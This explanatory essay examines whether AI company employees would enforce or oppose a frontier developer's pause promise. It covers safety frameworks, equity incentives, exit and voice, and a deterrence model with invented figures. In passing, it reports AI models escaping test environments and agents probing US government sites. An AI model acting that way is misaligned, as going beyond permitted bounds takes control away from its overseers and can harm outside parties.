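# AI company employees as enforcers or opponents of a developer pause

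## What a pause promise is and what staff can do about it

A pause promise is a public statement by a frontier developer that it will stop or delay training or releasing models under stated conditions, usually when a model becomes dangerous faster than the company can make it safe. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Several of them have made pause promises since 2023. The company that makes the promise also mostly decides whether the conditions have been met.

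Employees do the work that a pause would halt, and they are among the first to know whether that work has really stopped. The company would struggle to replace some of them. Many also own part of the company and would lose money if it fell behind. People who follow the industry disagree about whether these facts make a company more or less likely to keep its promise.

### What the promises say

A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives the general form of a pause promise: if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or development until safeguard Y is in place. In the primer's example, a developer whose model can talk a novice through building a biological weapon promises to stop unless it can reliably keep that advice from users and keep the model from thieves. On a strict reading, the developer should not even store such a model without both protections,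 so it would probably have to halt development earlier, at the first warning signs.

Developers put these promises in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but laws have begun to cover them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

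Pause promises vary a good deal in how strictly they bind a company. Anthropic's original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Google DeepMind promised either to put development or release on hold or to add further precautions, such as better early-warning tests.

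Anthropic dropped its general commitment in February 2026. Under its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. Elsewhere it promises only to "strongly consider" stopping. The promise to delay therefore doesn't cover the hardest case of a unilateral pause, in which one developer pauses while rivals that are close behind and less careful continue.

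Under the 2023 wording, an employee who wanted to hold the company to its word needed to know what the model could do and which safeguards were missing. Now the employee also needs to know how far along competitors are, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell.

### Stopping training and withholding release

A company can pause training without pausing release, or the reverse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets different capability thresholds for restricting the two. When a model reaches "High" capability, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. When a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In computer security, for example, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when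 given only a goal.

Some proposals go further. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, would have a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stop training that model and similar ones, and not release them. The developer would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research, so that others could not quickly build the same thing.

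OpenAI's stops in 2026 were narrower than that. In July one of its unreleased models escaped a test environment, and the AI start-up Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests went ahead.

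In September OpenAI again halted training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. ChatGPT kept running as normal, according to the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after eleven days by Radar Digital's count (*OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Its statement about the restart came on 23 October (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Employees on those runs presumably knew about the restart three weeks earlier.

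These episodes show that a frontier developer can stop for a while, but they are much weaker evidence of how staff would react to a long stop. Eleven days is short, whereas a pause promise has no natural end date. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that nobody has solved how to get models to refuse dangerous requests reliably, or can guarantee a solution by any particular date. A company that had promised to pause until there was a solution might wait for years.

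### Who would have to stop work

Capabilities staff are the researchers and engineers whose work makes models more powerful. A halt to training affects them first. Withholding a model's release affects them much less, because they can keep improving the model before customers can buy it.

Safety staff work on making models controllable, testing them for danger or preventing misuse. They would mostly have more to do during a pause. When OpenAI moved its research onto more secure systems in August 2026, it gave safety work priority. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources toward safety work.

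Product staff build and sell the services that run on finished models. They can keep working through a training halt, at least until the existing models seem outdated, but a withheld release leaves them with nothing new to sell. A company may also move them to other work. Beijing Business Today reported, without giving a source, that Anthropic had transferred about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after its models broke out of test environments. Policy staff, who deal with governments and write much of what the company says publicly about risk, would probably be busier than ever.

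Executives decide whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need explicit approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

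A training halt idles a fairly small but influential group. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay from an online forum, argues that capabilities staff tend to have the highest status and long-standing connections in the company, which would help them rally everyone else. A reader replied that the disruption need not spread far, because the people who keep the servers running or clean the data can do the same job whatever the research is for. Both points seem plausible. The essay's author admits to knowing almost nothing about how these companies run internally, so the argument rests on incentives rather than on evidence of what staff have done.

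### The money

Pay is a large part of those incentives, and four terms come up constantly.

**Equity** means shares, options or similar claims on a company's value that employees hold as part of their pay. It gains value when investors expect the company to grow, so a long pause could reduce that value. One forum post, *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, proposes that a company warn every new employee about this risk.

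**Vesting** is the schedule by which an employee comes to own promised equity. On a common American schedule, nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter of the grant does. The rest vests in instalments over the next three years. Anyone who resigns normally gives up whatever has not yet vested.

A **tender offer** is an arranged sale in which employees of a private company sell shares to investors or to the company at a set price. Private shares have no open market, so staff whose shares are worth a lot may have no other good way to sell them. The company generally controls when the sale happens and who may take part.

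A **lock-up** is a period after a stock market listing, often about six months, when employees are not allowed to sell their shares. If the company announced a pause during that time and the share price fell, staff would have to keep their shares until the lock-up ended.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation goes wrong, and his terms have become standard. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee quits. Voice means staying and trying to change things, through anything from a quiet complaint to open protest. For Hirschman, loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so more inclined to speak up.

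Hirschman studied how exit and voice affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person complaining could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. He had noticed something like this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to road transport, and the railways could survive without their money.

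He was writing about declining organisations, whose members broadly agree on what improvement would look like. Staff don't agree in this way about a pause, and may differ over whether the company is failing by pausing or by refusing to. They may also be loyal to the company's leaders or to the promise those leaders made. Staff can therefore use any action open to them either to support a pause or to oppose one.

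| Act | In support of a pause | Against a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing internally | A safety researcher tells leaders that a model has crossed a threshold | A research lead argues that the test was flawed, or that rivals will overtake |
| Refusing work | An engineer declines to start a training run that lacks the required safeguards | A team declines a transfer to safety work, or quietly carries on with the halted research |
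| Signing letters | Staff publicly call on the board to honour the framework | Staff threaten to leave together unless the board lifts the pause |
| Reporting to outsiders | An employee tells a regulator that the company skipped its danger tests | An employee tells investors or journalists that leaders have exaggerated the danger |
| Resigning | A researcher leaves and explains publicly that the company broke its promise | A researcher leaves because the pause has frozen the work they came to do |
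| Moving to a rival | A researcher joins a developer with a stricter policy | A researcher takes their know-how to a developer that has not paused |

Resigning and moving to a rival are forms of exit, and arguing, signing and reporting are forms of voice. Refusal falls between the two, because the employee withdraws labour but keeps the job.

Companies have built some of the ways staff can support a pause into their own procedures. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, an automatic alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This pause is very small, but ordinary staff can start it without asking the board.

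Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its RSP anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, so a sizeable group can notice if the public version is misleading. But the reporting channel is for breaches of the policy, so it offers little to someone who thinks the policy itself is too weak. Alaga and Schuett suggest that employees who learn of skipped danger tests could also go to a regulator or an ethics board, so that the company would no longer be judging itself.

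Opponents of a pause have no comparable procedure and may not need one. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the forum essay predicts a backlash of similar size if a company paused overnight. It describes moving to a rival as the most damaging response, because the paused company loses its best people, a competitor speeds up, and one more developer reaches the dangerous stage that the pause was meant to keep everyone away from. A researcher who resigns in support of a pause has a less direct effect, unless the company badly needed that person or the public pays attention.

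How much these acts achieve depends on leverage, meaning how much staff can harm the company by leaving, refusing work or speaking out. Some observers expect staff to use it to enforce pause promises, because many joined out of concern about AI's dangers and will know when leaders break their word. Others expect staff to oppose a pause, because it would freeze their projects, reduce the value of their equity and give them a reason to join a rival. A third group doubts that staff have much power either way, because it expects executives, investors, competitors and governments to decide whether a pause happens.

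## The case that staff enforce pause promises

A company that broke a pause promise would need its employees to start the training run, and some of them would know that the promised safeguard was missing. Leaders may keep the promise if they expect trouble from employees who care about it and are hard to replace.

### Staff learn of a breach first

In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies complained that outsiders cannot see what the companies' systems can do, how good the protective measures are, or how likely the various harms are. They said the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and no duty to share it with anyone else. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, the signatories wrote, "current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them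 accountable".

A pause promise depends on facts that outsiders mostly learn from the developer. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts, makes a similar point about AI regulation. She thinks it cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*).

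It is less clear how many employees would notice a breach. Anthropic guarantees that at least 200 employees will see its full risk reports, which is roughly one in twelve if it employs more than 2,500 people, as Fortune (2026) reports. That may well be enough, since an employee who notices a breach can tell others.

### Why staff might act

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, probably makes the fullest case for staff power. The investor argues that employees hear more criticism than executives do, would lose less pride by changing their minds, and have less reason to maximise the share price whatever the consequences. They may therefore care more about AI's risks and give up more for their values. The investor says AI company executives privately agree that these employees may be the most powerful workforce in modern history.

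Anthropic seems to look for people who would accept a pause. It reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. According to Fortune, one person answered that they would not be happy. Most candidates can presumably guess which answer the company wants, so the question may not filter very well.

*Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a forum discussion from before the release of GPT-5, makes a different argument, based on incentives. A company that deploys powerful AI keeps much of the profit while everyone shares the danger, so its managers will tend to take more risk than the public would want. Ordinary workers gain less from speed and may lose their jobs to the systems they help build, so their interests should be closer to the public's.

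The commenter who made this argument restricted it to workers without stock options, such as content moderation contractors. This seriously limits the argument, because the researchers a developer most needs to keep are often the ones with the most equity. It therefore works best for people with little leverage. Another participant had spoken to some employees of major AI companies and thought them less concerned about safety than their managers. This impression counts against the argument, though the participant acknowledged that it rested on only a few conversations.

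### The argument from scarce talent

Staff can deter a company from breaking a pause promise only if losing them would hurt it. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of activism and attributed its successes to a shared culture and to strong bargaining power, which came from high demand for a limited supply of skilled people. In one well-known success, Google employees pressed the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites this case alongside Belfield's explanation. Google let the contract lapse, but the data company Palantir took over the work (Lovely, *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*).

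An accomplished technologist once told the Brookings investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but the investor believes that very few people can extend what the best models do. Thousands of people could fill most jobs at a typical technology company, but a frontier developer needs researchers with doctorate-level training who can manage tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once, and it takes years to train more of them.

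At DeepMind, Steinhorn reports, the technology changes so quickly that newcomers' training may be out of date before they finish it. The company worries so much about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. Developers already find it almost as hard to keep elite researchers as to hire them, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). This could also weaken staff's leverage, because companies that regularly lose star researchers may have learned to survive their departures.

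The blogger Scott Alexander argued in November 2026 that a company would negotiate if a dozen of its top researchers threatened to leave. He also opposes telling safety-minded employees to quit, a position that Mowshowitz (2026) disputes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's two positions are compatible, since employees can threaten to leave a company only while they still work there.

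Researchers have already won some concessions. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the reason was how quickly the company's technology was advancing. Executives also faced a public backlash, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to staff.

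These concessions also cost little. Training a single model can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Brookings investor, and a long pause could easily cost more than a cancelled donation. Lovely is sympathetic to staff power but thinks that while AI workers can influence whether their employer signs a military contract, they probably cannot turn it away from its main project.

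### The enforcement condition

A simple model makes it easier to see when a threat from staff would be enough. It has four quantities:

- *d* is the chance that staff detect a breach.
- *a* is the chance that they act, if they detect it.
- *L* is the company's loss if they act.
- *G* is the company's gain from breaking the promise, before any reaction from staff.

Suppose that leaders are deciding whether to break a pause promise. If they do, the company gains *G*. It loses *L* only if staff both detect the breach and act on it, and the chance of that is *d* × *a*. The expected loss is therefore *d* × *a* × *L*. If leaders care only about the expected gain or loss, staff deter the breach when

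*d* × *a* × *L* > *G*

Whether staff deter a breach of a pause promise depends on how leaders expect them to react. If leaders wrongly assume that staff will tolerate a breach, they will go ahead, and staff can then punish the company but will be too late to prevent the breach.

The loss *L* includes more than missing labour, because a departing researcher may also strengthen a rival or damage the company's reputation. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to the risk of human extinction from AI surged when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of it. Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to that attention.

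Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has promised to pause until a safeguard works and expects this to take four months. Each month of delay would cost it $500 million, so *G* is $2 billion. Staff have a 90% chance of detecting a breach. If they do, there is a 20% chance that a dozen top researchers walk out, which would cost the company $5 billion. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × $5 billion, or $0.9 billion, which is less than *G*, so the company breaks its promise.

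The same threat would have enforced a shorter pause. At $500 million a month, an expected loss of $0.9 billion is enough for a pause of just under 1.8 months. The table shows how this limit shifts when one term changes.

| Invented case | *d* | *a* | *L* | Expected loss | Limit on the pause staff can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.2 | $5 billion | $0.9 billion | 1.8 months |
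| Staff are certain to detect a breach | 1.0 | 0.2 | $5 billion | $1.0 billion | 2.0 months |
| A walkout costs twice as much | 0.9 | 0.2 | $10 billion | $1.8 billion | 3.6 months |
| Staff are more likely to act | 0.9 | 0.5 | $5 billion | $2.25 billion | 4.5 months |

Only the last change secures the four-month pause. Doubling *a* has the same effect as doubling *L*, so the term with the most room to rise matters most. Here that is the chance that staff act, which starts low and could rise fivefold. Detection is already close to certain in this example, and the cost of a walkout depends largely on how many other people have the same skills, which staff cannot easily change. In a very secretive company, detection might matter more.

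If *L* is smaller than *G*, increasing *d* or *a* will not deter the company. Because *d* and *a* are probabilities, they cannot exceed 1, and even staff who were certain to notice and act would not be enough.

The values of *a* and *L* must also describe the same act. One resignation is much more likely than a walkout by a dozen people, but it usually costs the company far less. If there were a 90% chance that one researcher would resign over a detected breach, at a cost of $100 million, the expected loss would be only $81 million. Staff therefore need to threaten to act together, but each may hesitate for fear of ending up alone.

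*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum proposal from May 2026, addresses this problem with a conditional pledge. Researchers would agree to stop capabilities work for a set number of months, but only once enough employees at every frontier developer had signed. Until then, a website would keep their names secret and publish the number of signers at each company without naming the companies. The proposal aims to slow the whole industry, but staff could use a similar pledge to back one company's promise. Such a pledge would raise *a* for a large walkout, and a published count could help convince leaders that the threat was real.

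### Four questions for the evidence

The chance that staff act depends on whether they want to and whether they can bear the cost. In the example, the 20% might come from a 50% chance that the key researchers want the promise kept and a 40% chance that, if so, they can afford to walk out. Splitting *a* in this way leaves four questions about staff:

1. Do staff know that the company has broken its promise?
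2. Do they want a pause?
3. Can they afford to act?
4. Would losing them hurt the company?

The terms multiply, so a very poor answer to any one of these questions can undo good answers to the rest. For example, well-informed and committed researchers won't deter anyone if they can't risk their jobs.

Researchers may lose their leverage quickly. Lovely expects this to happen once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, which the companies are trying to achieve. DeepMind employees gave Steinhorn the same reason for forming a union now.

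### Staff who oppose a pause have leverage too

The argument from scarce talent also applies to staff who oppose a pause. If a dozen researchers can hold a company to a pause by threatening to leave, a similar group can use the same threat to end it.

The condition needs one more term to allow for this. Let *a*′ be the chance that opponents act if the company pauses, and *L*′ the loss they would cause. Opponents do not have to detect anything, since the company would have to tell them to stop work. By breaking its promise, the company avoids an expected loss of *a*′ × *L*′, so supporters of the pause succeed only when

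*d* × *a* × *L* > *G* + *a*′ × *L*′

In the last row of the table, supporters threatened the company with an expected loss of $2.25 billion if it broke its promise, against a gain of $2 billion. If there is also a 10% chance that opponents walk out when the company keeps its promise, also at a cost of $5 billion, the gain from breaking it rises by $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion. This exceeds the expected loss, so the company breaks its promise.

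Defenders of staff power can reply that one group may be harder to replace than the other. If safety-minded people hold a large share of the key roles, *L* could be much bigger than *L*′, even if most employees would rather carry on. Some senior staff at Anthropic share Coxon's fears. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced AI systems, said that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

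Two examples cannot show how views vary across a company's key roles, and both people lead safety research. Their departure would embarrass Anthropic and might delay a release that needed their teams' work, but capabilities staff could keep training models without them. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low, so it is unclear whether he would want to stop any particular training run. The reply would be much stronger if the researchers who lead the largest training runs held similar views and were prepared to leave over them.

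## The case that staff push against a pause

Capabilities staff would have to give up the most in a pause, and they are the employees a developer most needs to keep. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum essay from the months after OpenAI's staff revolt of November 2023, argues that leaders who expect a pause to drive away their best researchers have a strong reason never to start one.

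### Why a company might never start

The essay assumes that developers have almost no plans for what their staff would do during a pause. If a pause began overnight, many senior people would have to change jobs within the company. Others would have little to do, and the company might fire them.

Staff who objected to the pause could undermine it without leaving or secretly training a large model. A company that has stopped its large runs may still let researchers test new methods on small models, and it could use any improvements they find when training resumes. The pause would then delay the next model by less than the length of the pause. Moving these researchers to safety work may not help much because, as one of the essay's readers pointed out, many techniques that make models safer also make them more capable.

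Staff could also leave for a rival. The essay predicts that companies that pause will steadily lose people to companies that don't, in which case the most skilled researchers would gather at the developers least willing to stop.

If leaders foresee a staff revolt and break their promise to pause, employees who oppose the pause get their way without threatening anyone. This makes the theory hard to test, because leaders who fear a revolt never pause, so there is no revolt to observe.

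Staff can also prevent a pause when they judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the RSP in February 2026 felt enormous pressure under the old version to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. The opposite conclusion could have forced the company to stop. The employee did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (Scholl, 2024) proposes removing one source of such pressure. An evaluator who owns part of the company may lose money by reporting that a model is dangerous.

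### What a pause would cost them

Most obviously, staff would lose money on their equity. One reader of the forum essay thought this was extremely important, because a share in future profits would lose most of its value if capabilities work stopped.

Money doesn't decide the matter for everyone. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his stock there would have begun to vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made it easier to give up the Anthropic stock.

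Researchers also build their careers on what they publish and release, and a long pause leaves a gap in that record. Alaga and Schuett's version would be especially hard on them, since the company would also stop publishing related research. Their skills may become outdated too. If DeepMind's technology changes as quickly as its employees told Steinhorn, a researcher who spent two years away from the largest models might return with methods that nobody uses any more.

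Staff may also oppose a pause for a less material reason. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and quit around August 2026, partly from doubt that the world was better off because the company existed. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh describes having been proud of the work and finding it "deeply unsettling" to think that it might have done harm. A pause would force the same thought on everyone whose project it stopped, because the company would be telling them that their work had become dangerous.

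Loyalty to a chief executive could lead staff to tolerate a pause that the executive announces but oppose one that the board imposes over the executive's objections. OpenAI staff quickly sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, though that dispute was not about a pause. Close colleagues may also leave together, so a company that loses a respected research lead may lose much of the team too.

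### Principled opposition

Some staff would oppose a pause even if they had nothing to lose from it. One reason is that they believe AI's benefits are urgent. If, to use invented numbers, a future model would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, a six-month pause would lead to 50,000 deaths that the model would have prevented.

This is a serious harm, but it does little by itself to settle whether a pause is worthwhile. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a pause saves more lives on average than it loses as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 160,000. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, as Hubinger does, can't easily reject a pause on these grounds alone. They would also have to doubt that the pause makes AI safer, or expect far larger benefits from AI.

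The belief that a less careful rival would take the lead creates this doubt. Zarkesh explains that if people at Anthropic think the company is more likely than its competitors to do good, "there is a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". By Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and eventually it came to favour pushing towards AI that builds better AI. Zarkesh joined largely because of the belief in a more careful developer, and now worries about where that belief leads.

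The employee who led the RSP rewrite had pushed for about a year to remove the binding promise to pause unilaterally, and still opposes such a promise. In a personal post about the change, the employee argued that some companies close behind would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". There may also be a long period when a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone else that they are dangerous, and a company that paused then might seem to be raising a false alarm. The employee left open a unilateral pause in some situations, and would not want Anthropic to continue with high-risk systems if the whole industry could stop instead.

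So at least one employee has helped undo a pause promise, apparently by persuading colleagues and without threatening to leave. The enforcement condition leaves out this kind of influence because it covers only the losses staff can impose on the company.

Fear of a technology doesn't always stop people from building it. A reader of the forum essay pointed out that tens of thousands of people worked eagerly on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, even though they knew the danger to their own country.

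Two hypotheticals would help separate principle from self-interest. If the company guaranteed everyone's money, staff who cared only about their equity should drop their objection. If every rival agreed to pause too, staff who feared a careless rival should drop theirs, but those who thought the benefits were urgent would object even more.

Many staff would probably welcome the second offer. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A person could sign that letter and still oppose a unilateral pause. Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher at OpenAI, goes further and favours voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules for all companies, according to Fortune (2026). Curi describes elite researchers as the leaders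 of the recent rebellions inside AI companies, so high status does not reliably make people oppose caution.

People may not know which motive is moving them. Zarkesh noticed that the more charitably Anthropic's staff viewed OpenAI, the harder it became to justify their own company's speed on safety grounds. This gave them a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, and Zarkesh saw the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. Coxon described to Axios what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Both are former employees who left with doubts, so they may judge more harshly than those who stayed. A convenient belief can also be true, and leaders would need to find out whether a rival is careless, whatever the motives of the people who raise the concern.

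### How leavers can cancel a pause

People who leave a developer know what it tried and what failed, which could save a rival months of experiments. They also know things that developers guard closely, which Zarkesh says include how their base models descend from one another, how well those models predict text and how fast they are improving. OpenAI has since published its own prediction figures, so that knowledge is now less valuable to anyone who poaches its staff.

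Suppose a careful developer would reach some dangerous capability in month 12, and a less careful rival in month 15. The careful developer pauses for six months, which moves its date to month 18. If nobody leaves, the rival gets there first, in month 15, so the pause delays the capability by only three months. If staff who leave speed up the rival by three months, it gets there in month 12, when the careful developer would have without the pause. The pause then causes no delay, and the less careful company is six months ahead.

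More generally, let *p* be the length of the pause, *g* the careful developer's original lead and *s* the time that departing staff save the rival. The pause delays the first arrival by the smaller of *p* and *g* − *s*. If *s* is larger than *g*, the dangerous capability arrives earlier than without a pause.

| Invented case | Careful developer arrives | Rival arrives | Effect on first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
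| No pause | Month 12 | Month 15 | None |
| Six-month pause, nobody leaves | Month 18 | Month 15 | 3 months later |
| Leavers save the rival 3 months | Month 18 | Month 12 | None |
| Leavers save the rival 5 months | Month 18 | Month 10 | 2 months earlier |
| Leavers save it 3 months, but it began 12 months behind | Month 18 | Month 21 | 6 months later |

Employees who leave therefore matter most in a close race. A developer with a year's lead could lose the same people and still get the full benefit of its pause. Even in a close race, a pause can be worthwhile if much of the danger comes from the careful developer's own model, for example because someone might steal it. Whatever the rival builds, the pause keeps the developer from building that model before the safeguards are ready.

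The value of *s* is the least certain part of the example. A dozen recruits could easily save a rival three months if they know how to fix a problem that has held it up for months. If the rival already has a similar method, they might save it only a few days.

### When staff would stay

How staff react depends on how long they expect the pause to last. They had little reason to give up unvested equity and start again elsewhere to escape OpenAI's eleven-day halt in September 2026. OpenAI resumed training afterwards, so it had evidently kept enough of the people it needed. This is weak evidence against the essay, whose argument concerns pauses long enough to justify years of paid leave.

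A company that pauses until it has fixed a problem cannot tell staff when the pause will end, so they have to guess. An open-ended halt that turns out to last two weeks might alarm them more than a three-month halt with a fixed end. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August 2026, reports that Altman also said after the July incident that OpenAI might have to slow development to give society time to adapt. The post quotes a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, who thinks politics would make it virtually impossible to end a pause. The argument was mainly about government-imposed pauses, but an employee who believed something similar about their own company would have a reason to leave on the first day.

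The theory also holds only if rivals are hiring. They were in June 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading researchers had far outpaced supply. But people don't always move to the fastest developer. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and Fortune suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety had attracted other top engineers too. A company that kept its promise to pause might recruit a few people for the same reason.

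Staff who oppose a pause because they fear a careless rival are the least likely to join that rival, since joining it would help bring about what they fear. They have more reason to stay and argue. Staff who want money or interesting work, or who think the benefits of AI cannot wait, are more likely to join a careless rival and speed it up. If the first group is large, a company could face fierce opposition to a pause and still lose few people to its competitors.

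Finally, the essay assumes that a paused company would struggle to find other work for its researchers. One reader thought a company could gradually move them into safety work if a large share of its staff already did it, but not if its safety effort was tiny. Another countered that software companies often move people between very different teams, and that good researchers probably already have ideas for safety projects. The author replied that large companies rarely change direction within days or weeks unless something forces them to, as COVID-19 did.

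Anthropic has since provided some evidence for the readers' side. Zarkesh reports that the company delayed its next frontier pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. But Anthropic is a favourable case because it tries to hire people who care about safety. A developer that hired mainly for speed might find far fewer volunteers.

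One reader of the essay doubted that keeping researchers from joining rivals would work for long. The reader argued that tens of thousands of newcomers could learn the same skills, and that self-improving AI would let a less scrupulous developer replace scarce researchers with computing power.

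## The case that staff have little power either way

Skeptics of staff power think employees can delay or embarrass a company but not change what it finally does. The success of OpenAI's 2023 staff revolt counts against this view, though skeptics can point to many employee campaigns that failed.

AI employees may share some of this pessimism. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,300 of them signed the July 2026 letter about slowing AI, which asked the US government, rather than their employers, to act. They may have appealed to the government only because they want every company to slow down together.

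### How companies handle dissent

A company can fire staff who cause trouble. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, Lovely reports, and in October 2026 OpenAI fired three for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets It! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) examines newspaper reports of worker actions at Google and Microsoft. Successes such as the cancellation of Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, have become rarer. Abdalla attributes this partly to more retaliation and partly to clauses that prevent a company from cancelling a contract under pressure from its workers. A developer that had promised a customer its next model by a fixed date would have a similar reason to ignore its staff.

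Companies can also pay people to stay. By 2017, DeepMind's founders had grown worried about what Google would do with their inventions, and that year they tried to break away. According to Lovely, Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. They had leverage, since Google paid to keep them, but it got them money rather than independence.

A company can also tell fewer people what a model can do. This lowers *d*, the chance that staff detect a broken promise, and there is often a good security reason for it. After early evidence in August 2026 suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). Such restrictions make a model harder to steal or misuse, but they may also leave most employees unable to check what their leaders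 tell them about it.

An employee who learns of a breach may not be free to discuss it. When Liguori resigned from DeepMind, she published an employment contract that barred researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now wants to amend these clauses, so the publicity had some effect. Anthropic has promised to share its full risk reports with some staff, which also makes secrecy harder, but the company can rewrite that policy.

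### Divided staff and rivals that keep going

No group speaks for all of a developer's employees. The union drive at DeepMind's London office began mainly out of anger about military uses of its technology. One employee involved told Steinhorn that people in the United States seem more worried about human extinction than about military contracts. The employee also said that Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted to their chief executive, Dario Amodei. A union that could stop weapons work might have no agreed position on a pause.

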